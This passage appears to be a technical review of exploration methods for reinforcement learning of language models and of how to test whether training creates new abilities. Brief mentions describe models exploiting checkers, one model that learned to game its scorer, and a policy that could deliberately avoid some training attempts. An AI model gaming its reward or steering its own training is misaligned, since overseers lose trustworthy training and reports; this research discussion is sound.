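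Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, applied this idea to GRPO. They add random noise to the weights, generate whole attempts with the noisy model, and use the results to update the original weights. Since the noisy model chose the tokens, they multiply each token's update by

min(probability under the original model / probability under the noisy model, C)

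The cap C stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Too much noise would make the attempts incoherent, so the method adjusts the amount of noise during training. It reportedly achieves higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO at large k.

A policy that generates its own training attempts could also avoid some of them deliberately.

### Bonuses for novel attempts

A novelty bonus rewards attempts that differ from others, which requires a measure of difference. Two answers can share few words and still use the same method. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore compare the model's internal activations. They average the last layer's activations over all the tokens of an answer and compress the result to a list h of 512 numbers. For a group of G attempts, they calculate

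M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_G h_Gᵀ

new reward of attempt i = rᵢ + β × hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and β sets the size of the bonus. The matrix M records which directions the group's activations already cover, so an attempt in a rarely used direction gets a larger bonus. For example, if λ is 1, seven attempts have the same h of length 1, and the eighth has an h of length 1 at right angles to theirs, then each of the seven gets a bonus of 0.125β and the eighth gets 0.5β.

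Before training with the bonus, Tuyls and colleagues tested whether this kind of novelty helps find right answers. They sampled a large pool of answers, picked the most varied ones, and counted how many they had to check before finding a right one. For a model with 14 billion weights, this was more than 50% more efficient than picking at random on four of the five tasks. The gains were largest on hard questions. For the weakest models, which had poorer internal representations, the method was no better than random picking or was worse. It also didn't help when they sampled the pool at a high temperature, probably because incoherent answers look novel too.

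They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus. On the AIME 2024 competition, the resulting model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems. Across three maths tests, the model trained with the bonus needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. At large k, the GRPO model fell below the starting model, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded it. At small k, the bonus led to a limited loss in performance.

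The bonus gives a signal even when every attempt in a group fails, but that signal rewards difference rather than correctness. If the method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, one unusual failure alongside seven similar ones gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone success would, however small β is. M also starts afresh with each batch, so an idea that failed a hundred steps ago can earn the full bonus again.

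### Giving rare successes more weight

Training can reward a group for containing at least one success, which means maximising pass@k instead of the average reward. For a problem with success rate p, the goal becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the plain push is multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, this is nearly 8 for a very rare success but only 0.06 at a success rate of one half. Training therefore does little to make a fairly common success reliable, and single-attempt accuracy can suffer. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* suggests starting with a high k and lowering it during training, and reports that this improves both pass@1 and pass@k.

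Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the logarithm of p, as ordinary classifiers do for the correct label. They call the method MaxRL. The logarithm multiplies the plain push by 1/p, and it has an exact link to pass@k:

gradient of ln p = gradient of pass@1 + ½ × gradient of pass@2 + ⅓ × gradient of pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. A group of N attempts can estimate the first N terms without bias by averaging the update directions of the successful attempts alone. Larger groups therefore change the objective itself, whereas in ordinary training they only reduce noise. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues subtract a baseline and skip groups without a success, which gives

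advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group mean

A lone success among eight then has an advantage of 7, compared with 2.6 in the original GRPO. In the earlier two-answer case, the objectives compare as follows, assuming exact gradients:

| Objective | Multiplier at p = 0.001 | Multiplier at p = 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 506 |
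| Pass@8 | 7.9 | 0.06 | 77 |
| First 8 terms of ln p | 8.0 | 2.0 | 65 |
| ln p in full | 1,000 | 2 | 4 |

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximise the exact logarithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from its low starting success rate, even with 1,024 attempts per image. With enough attempts, MaxRL closely followed training on the exact logarithm.

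They then trained small transformers on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than plain reinforcement learning with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of grade-school maths problems, MaxRL improved more slowly than the other methods at first, but they peaked after about 10 passes through the data and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

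Training for two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, used 16 attempts per problem and ran for 1,000 steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four maths tests, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k. MaxRL's pass@k was also higher than the starting model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test.

The method still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. It also magnifies whatever the checker accepts on hard problems, including lucky guesses and exploits. If the only attempt that passes on an impossible problem is a reward hack, it gets the largest possible weight. *RL2ML* (2026) describes objectives with multipliers between the plain 1 and the full 1/p, which can be used to limit this effect.

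### Replaying past successes

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an attempt for one or a few updates and then discards it. Replay stores successful attempts and trains on them again. In GRPO, for example, a stored success can replace one attempt in a group of eight failed attempts, so that the group provides a training signal.

*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version for games. For a stored action a in situation s that led to a total reward R, the extra loss is

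−ln π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

Here π(a|s) is the current probability of the action and V(s) is the critic's estimate of the reward to come. The loss is zero unless the stored action led to more reward than V(s), so the agent learns to repeat only those actions.

Replay is fast because it trains the policy on a rare success far more often than the policy would produce it. Repeating the answer in every batch amounts to training on demonstrations, so the answer becomes common much sooner once the run has found it. Fully correcting for how rarely the policy gives the answer would remove most of this speedup.

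In the PantryPlan study, replay did far better than a KL penalty on the mathematical task, which is some evidence that replay helps in language models. But replay can make a model memorise the first solution it finds, and it repeats a lucky guess or an exploit as readily as a sound solution. Keeping several different solutions per problem and rechecking them before reuse reduces both risks.

### Novelty search and Go-Explore

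Lehman and Stanley showed in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that ignoring the goal can be the best way to reach it. They evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through mazes. Ordinary evolution favoured robots that finished close to the exit. In a deceptive maze, the spots closest to the exit in a straight line are dead ends, so selection by distance favours robots that get stuck in them.

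Novelty search scores a robot only by how far its final position is from the k nearest positions that other robots have reached:

novelty = (1/k) × (sum of the distances to those k positions)

Novelty search compares each robot with the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Once many robots have ended in a dead end, another that stops there gets a low score, so evolution favours robots that reach somewhere new. In the hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when using the ordinary score.

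When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep finding new places outside. Search using the ordinary score succeeded in 2. Novelty search works only if the space of different behaviours is small enough to explore, or if the measure of novelty ignores most of the useless behaviours.

Go-Explore applied a similar archive to video games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, tackled Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must complete long sequences of jumps and climbs before earning any points. Their algorithm works in these steps:

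1. Shrink each screen to a coarse image and treat screens with the same image as one place.
2. Choose a place from the archive, favouring ones that seem promising, and restore the saved game at that point.
3. Take random actions from there, and save any new places or better routes to old ones.
4. Repeat, then train a neural network on the best routes, so that it can play without restoring saved games.

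Go-Explore returns to a place it has already reached before exploring further, so the search does not have to repeat a long chain of lucky actions. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. With hand-written knowledge about the game, such as the player's position and the number of keys held, it averaged more than 650,000.

The same approach could work for a written proof, because a text prefix is as easy to restore as a saved game. Many tasks with live tools, however, cannot be reset. The main risk is a poor definition of "place". A definition that is too coarse makes the archive merge situations that need different actions, and one that is too fine fills it with trivial variations.

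### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies (ES) search the weights directly. Each step makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise εₙ to each copy's weights, and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

θ ← θ + a × (1/N) × Σ zₙεₙ

Here a is the step size and zₙ is a copy's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Before this rescaling, the average update follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the mean reward over randomly perturbed weights around θ. The update can therefore respond to an improvement beyond a plateau. Suppose the reward is 0 below θ = 1 and 1 above it. At θ = 0 the ordinary gradient is zero, but with noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2.3% of copies land above 1, and a population of 30 has a 50% chance of including at least one such copy.

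In a model with billions of weights, that chance would be tiny unless many directions led to improvement. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that 30 copies were enough to train models with up to 8 billion weights on Countdown. Averaged over seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, and the better GRPO setting raised it by 21.4. ES raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO reached only 0.5%. ES also saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need backpropagation, the calculation that produces gradients.

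A replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reversed the ranking, with GRPO winning seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the two studies got similar results from ES, 16.8% and 15.2%. But GRPO reached at most 14.5% in the first study and 37.6% in the second, so much of ES's original advantage may reflect a weak GRPO baseline.

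ES has a clearer advantage when a model gets many attempts. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation and averaged the results over several tests:

| Starting model | Pass@1: start, GRPO, ES | Pass@32: start, GRPO, ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0, 42.9, 41.5 | 80.2, 79.9, 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
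| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1, 61.0, 59.6 | 83.0, 81.5, 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7, 52.9, 49.9 | 77.4, 78.0, 78.9 |

GRPO always has the better pass@1 and ES the better pass@32. But ES improves only a little on the starting model, and it slightly lowered the 7-billion-weight model's pass@1.

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. On three tests, one maths model trained with ES solved 84 problems that it had got wrong before training and failed 24 that it had got right. With reinforcement learning, it gained 52 and lost 106. For the larger models, however, they compared ES with published models that other groups had trained, so differences in the training recipe may explain part of the gap.

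ES also changes the weights much more than GRPO does. Ba and colleagues found that it moved them 41 to 44 times as far. Abdi and colleagues blame such large changes for a drop of about 10% on an unrelated test as training continued. Ba and colleagues found little loss on other tasks and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. Because these findings conflict, it is sensible to test unrelated skills during an ES run.

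### Random search around a pretrained model

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) removes even the repeated updates. Its method makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with randomly changed weights, scores them on a small training set, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. All the copies can run at once, so one search took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. However, answering a question takes 50 times as much computation as with a single model.

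Gan and Isola argue that large pretrained models are surrounded by specialists in different tasks. Their method tries random changes to a model's weights. The share of changes that improved performance grew with model size, and the method failed on very small models and on models without pretraining. Much of the improvement was superficial, though. On grade-school maths, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 points from better answer formatting and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

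Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the gains do not require new weights. They left the model unchanged and added a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected and voted as before. On a maths test where the model scored 63.3% with greedy decoding, this method scored 81.3%. Random weight changes scored 80.7% with five times as many candidates, and voting over ordinary samples scored 77.7%. For strong models, most of the benefit comes from varied answers and voting, which make better use of what the model can already do.

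Random search also misses behaviours that only a narrow range of weights produces. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), 300 random changes to each model's weights produced versions that were better at grade-school maths for 12 of 18 models, but no model improved on any of the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges.

### Turning discoveries into demonstrations

A search that is too slow or takes too much compute to run for every answer can still supply good training examples. If a success took thousands of attempts to find, training on it as a demonstration can make it common after a few updates. This is the purpose of the last step of Go-Explore.

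Gan and Isola did the same with their altered models. The best 50 wrote 25,000 answers to 500 training problems. They kept only hard problems, on which more than half of eight candidate answers were wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on the answers for two passes. This cost about 2% as much as the search:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | Vote of 50 altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
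| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.8% | 84.3% | 87.1% |

One fine-tuned model therefore kept most of the vote's benefit. Part of what it learned was probably how to format answers, as in the search itself.

Answers from slightly altered copies of a model should also be closer to its own style than human-written solutions are. Training on human-written solutions damaged performance in Qu and colleagues' experiments. The examples still need checking, because training on demonstrations teaches a lucky guess as effectively as a sound method. Rerunning a discovered strategy on new problems before fine-tuning helps to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning can then continue from the fine-tuned model, which produces the behaviour often enough for ordinary training to improve it.

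## Judging afterwards whether the behaviour is new

A trained model usually scores higher on single attempts than its starting model did. The higher score could mean that training added an ability, or that it only sharpened one by making answers the starting model sometimes gave much more frequent. Take the earlier example of a model that succeeds 20% of the time on half of its problems and never on the rest. Suppose two trained versions both double its average score from 10% to 20%. One now solves the first half 40% of the time and still fails on the second half. The other solves every problem 20% of the time. With 50 attempts per problem, the first version solves half the set and the second solves nearly all of it.

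### Running the comparison

Both models should get the same prompts and the same number of attempts, on problems outside the training set. The token limit should be at least as high as in training, and the results should include each model's share of unfinished attempts. Training often makes answers less varied, so repeating the comparison at a second temperature is useful.

Luck will account for many of the problems that only the trained model solves. Suppose both models solve each of 1,000 problems 10% of the time, so training changed nothing. With eight attempts per problem, the starting model fails completely on 43% of them, and the trained model solves 57% of those at least once, which gives about 245 apparent discoveries. There will also be about 245 apparent losses, so a fair comparison counts both. If the starting model then gets 56 more attempts at each apparent discovery, it will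 on average leave fewer than one of the 245 unsolved.

Researchers should sample fresh attempts from the trained model too, because its success may have been a fluke. A person should then read the answers that still pass, to rule out guesses and grading errors. Researchers can estimate how much chance contributes on a real problem set by splitting the starting model's attempts in half and comparing the halves as if they came from different models.

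### Starting models ahead at large k

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared starting models with their trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led on single attempts, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. One GRPO run on competition maths went as follows:

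| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A starting model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

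Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on a grade-school test, and to five of six on AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Coding problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, showed the same pattern. Guessing may have inflated the AIME figures, but it cannot explain the result as a whole.

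Their further claim, that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the starting model, has weaker support. It rests partly on perplexity, measured on answers to just two problems. The starting model gave the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as its own more typical answers. But perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one token that the starting model would produce once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

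Coverage did not always fall. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the starting model's 69.1%. By contrast, distillation, which is demonstration training on a stronger model's answers, produced a model that scored well above its starting model at every k.

### Tasks where training expanded coverage

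ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, is a prominent counterexample. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say its gains came on tasks where the starting model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that such evidence comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to isolate how a model found a new strategy.

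A single run can produce both outcomes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on 48,000 maths problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). On maths tests, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 mostly fell. On BoxNet, a task the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. This fits the earlier suggestion that studies disagree because their problems lie at different distances from the model's edge of competence.

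Even a gain at 1,024 attempts can come from sharpening. If the starting model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, it has a 22% chance of solving it within 1,024. Training could raise the rate to 1 in 100 without adding a new strategy, and success within 1,024 attempts would then be almost certain. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often a policy uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage.

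For each of 240 questions, they also had a language model label the strategy used in 16 answers from each model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the starting model to 2.66 for the trained model, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. The starting model did use binary search on a different question. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

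Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, using a small programming language they invented so that pretraining could not have included solutions. The language is based on a 2010 video game in which players sort robots by their coloured tape. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress.

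They then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. That share levelled off after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%. They continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward again. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

If the starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,300. But the training is poorly described as sharpening an existing ability, because ordinary training from the same starting model found no successes to reinforce. Giving credit for partial solutions changed the policy until complete solutions became likely enough to sample.

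The same partial credit never produced a complete solution on a harder family of puzzles. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, one complication at a time. It then solved 60–70% of tasks in several new combinations of those complications, up from nearly zero. It still solved almost none of the tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

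### Composing known skills

A new behaviour can be a combination of skills the model already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function after another. The trained model could handle combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's single steps. Next-token training on the same data did not teach composition, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions.

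In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k evidence for sharpening holds only on tasks where the starting model already does well given enough attempts.

Other researchers have had less success with composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained small algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if earlier demonstrations had included two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate maths skills after training, but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can merge two modules, whereas a maths problem may need a new line of reasoning.

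Some positive results cannot show whether a behaviour is new, because of how the researchers measured them. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on three-part problems after training on two-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. The score is an average over eight attempts, so the higher figure could come from sharpening, which makes correct answers the model could already produce more likely.

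The structure of solutions gives more information about whether a behaviour is new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree of operations. After training, models succeeded with tree shapes that had not appeared in training, and they learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an artificial grammar with a known pretraining distribution, which removes most of the doubt about what the starting model had already seen.

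### Twenty published models

In October 2026, Yang compared 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with the models they started from. The starting models were all "thinking" models, which already reasoned at length before answering. Each model made eight attempts per problem on two sets of physics problems and two of maths, at several token limits.

Yang splits every change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means ending an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished:

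finishing part = change in finishing rate × trained model's reliability

reliability part = starting model's finishing rate × change in reliability

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 44%. Finishing accounts for 11 points of the 14-point gain and reliability for 3. The remaining part is reach, the net score defined earlier, which counts a problem only if the model that failed it finished all eight attempts.

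At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Most of this was not due to knowledge the starting models lacked. Yang selected problems on which training had improved both finishing and accuracy at the 4,000-token limit. The trained models scored 68% on these problems, while the starting models improved from 44% to 80% when given 64,000 tokens. On problems selected at the 8,000-token limit, the starting models improved from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

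The results changed when each pair had the token limit of its own training run. In sixteen pairs, the starting model already nearly always finished, and the average physics gain was 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. In the other four, it was 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. That 0.2 understates the gain in reliability, because the problems that a model newly finishes tend to be hard. On problems that both models finished, reliability in these four pairs rose by 2.1 points.

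Reach averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets. Yang followed up 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at a limit of about 16,000 tokens:

| What happened to the apparent discovery | Number |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| It disappeared when both models answered again | 22 |
| The two answers differed only in form | 9 |
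| It held up as real physics | 3 |

Reading another 23 cases, without resampling, confirmed two more. In total, 5 of 144 apparent discoveries (3.5%) held up. Before any checking, losses were at least as common as gains. Across 5,400 combinations of a model pair and a problem, only the trained model succeeded in 392 and only the starting model in 457.

Yang also looked for new steps within the solutions. On problems the starting model solved in only one to four of eight attempts, language models read the solutions and identified 26 steps that made the trained model's answer right. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. For 17 of the 26, the starting model's wrong attempts included the step but failed to carry it through.

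The strict definition of reach keeps these figures low. If unfinished attempts counted as failures, the net reach of ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, would be 6.7 points at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. ProRL v2 also produced two of the five real discoveries. The main physics set contained only problems that another model could sometimes solve, which limits how much reach it can show. On a harder, unfiltered set, two models trained with hints repeatedly solved 19 problems that their starting models had failed, and reading the solutions confirmed 13 of them. New solutions were rare in these models, but they did occur.

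In a separate experiment, Yang tried to add knowledge deliberately. Yang trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in one of five ways, such as a hint or a teacher's derivation. Four of these methods did not demonstrably improve results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The fifth rewarded the model for the set-up, and the model learned to game the scorer. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but the rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. The runs had at most 60 updates, so they provide little evidence about long training.

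### Comparing tokens and internal features

Another approach is to find where the starting and trained models' answers diverge. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this for two trained models with 32 billion weights. The starting and trained models gave nearly the same next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and 98% for the other. When the second trained model supplied fewer than 4% of the tokens in the starting model's answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Inserting about 5% of the starting model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to about 8%.

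Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which of these decisions matter, using a model with 4 billion weights and 120 AIME problems. The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". The researchers made the starting model do the same, then also replaced its later tokens wherever the two models' favourite tokens differed:

| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 |
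|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 10.0% |
| Starting model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the starting model's own favourite at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The same, with the trained model's favourite at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

One word recovered about a third of the gain, and replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of it. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, but the mixture has to run both models at every step.

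Even if training changes only a few tokens, the starting model may have been very unlikely to make all the same choices, because their probabilities multiply. If the starting model gets each of 40 decisions right half the time, it gets all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. Comparing tokens shows where the models differ, but the starting model's probabilities at those points determine whether it could realistically have produced the whole answer by sampling.

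Du and colleagues made a similar comparison inside a network in September 2026. They applied the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to 13 checkpoints of a training run. Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

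In the same work, a model solved the 29 maths problems described earlier under greedy decoding only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. That is unsurprising given its high success rate on sampled attempts, so the result is little evidence about harder problems. Another 2,000 steps of training improved more than formatting, since accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

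### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, another way of sharpening the starting model might do as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried power sampling, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model)^α

with α above 1. Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token, but the result differs. Suppose an answer opens with A 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. Otherwise it opens with B and continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and opens with A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling compares 0.4² with 0.6² and opens with A only 31% of the time.

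Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates. It writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. Each time, it keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on each version's probability under the model. The method needs extra computation for every answer, but no training or reward. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched GRPO on a standard maths test, beat it on a coding test, and had better pass@k.

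Zhang and colleagues gained much less from power sampling with newer models. On the same maths test, it raised the score of their model with 4 billion weights from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding. The share of answers that did not reach a conclusion within about 8,000 tokens rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

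This failure does not refute the sharpening account. Power sampling favours answers that are already probable under the model, whereas reinforcement learning favours answers that earn reward. If a wrong answer has a probability of 30% and the right one 1%, power sampling with α = 4 makes the wrong answer 810,000 times as likely as the right one, up from 30 times.

### What each result supports

The same comparison works for any behaviour that a checker can recognise, with "shows the behaviour" in place of "is right".

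| Result | What one can say |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 rose, and nobody measured anything else | The model succeeds more often. Whether the ability is new remains open. |
| The gain disappears when both models get more tokens | Training taught the model to finish sooner. |
| Pass@1 rose, while pass@k at large k stayed level or fell | Training mainly sharpened existing answers, and may have made some rare ones rarer. |
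| Pass@k rose, but the starting model solves the new problems when resampled | A rare behaviour became common. |
| Apparent discoveries and losses are about equally common | There is no evidence of a net expansion. |
| The starting model fails in n further attempts, while the trained model succeeds repeatedly with sound reasoning | The behaviour is new at that number of attempts. The starting rate was probably below 3/n. |
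| The same, and the trained model also solves new kinds of problem that need the method | Training produced a general skill, and not just memorised answers. |
| The starting model can do every part but was never seen to combine them | The combination is new at that number of attempts. The parts are not. |

None of these results establishes that a behaviour was absent from the starting model. A behaviour that never appeared in the test may still occur too rarely for the test to detect, and training makes far more attempts than the test. The main run of Cheng and colleagues made about 1.6 million attempts, enough for about 16 examples of a strategy that occurs once in 100,000 attempts. Similarly, an answer that the trained model no longer gives in 1,024 attempts may only have become rarer.

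Reporting a change in rate is therefore more accurate than calling a behaviour new or old. If the starting model failed all 1,000 attempts and the trained model succeeds half the time, training has probably raised the rate at least 167-fold. If the training logs show the behaviour first appearing within a few steps, when the policy has hardly changed, the starting model could probably have produced it too. If it appears only after hundreds of steps, and saved checkpoints show its parts becoming more common before then, training probably built it up gradually.
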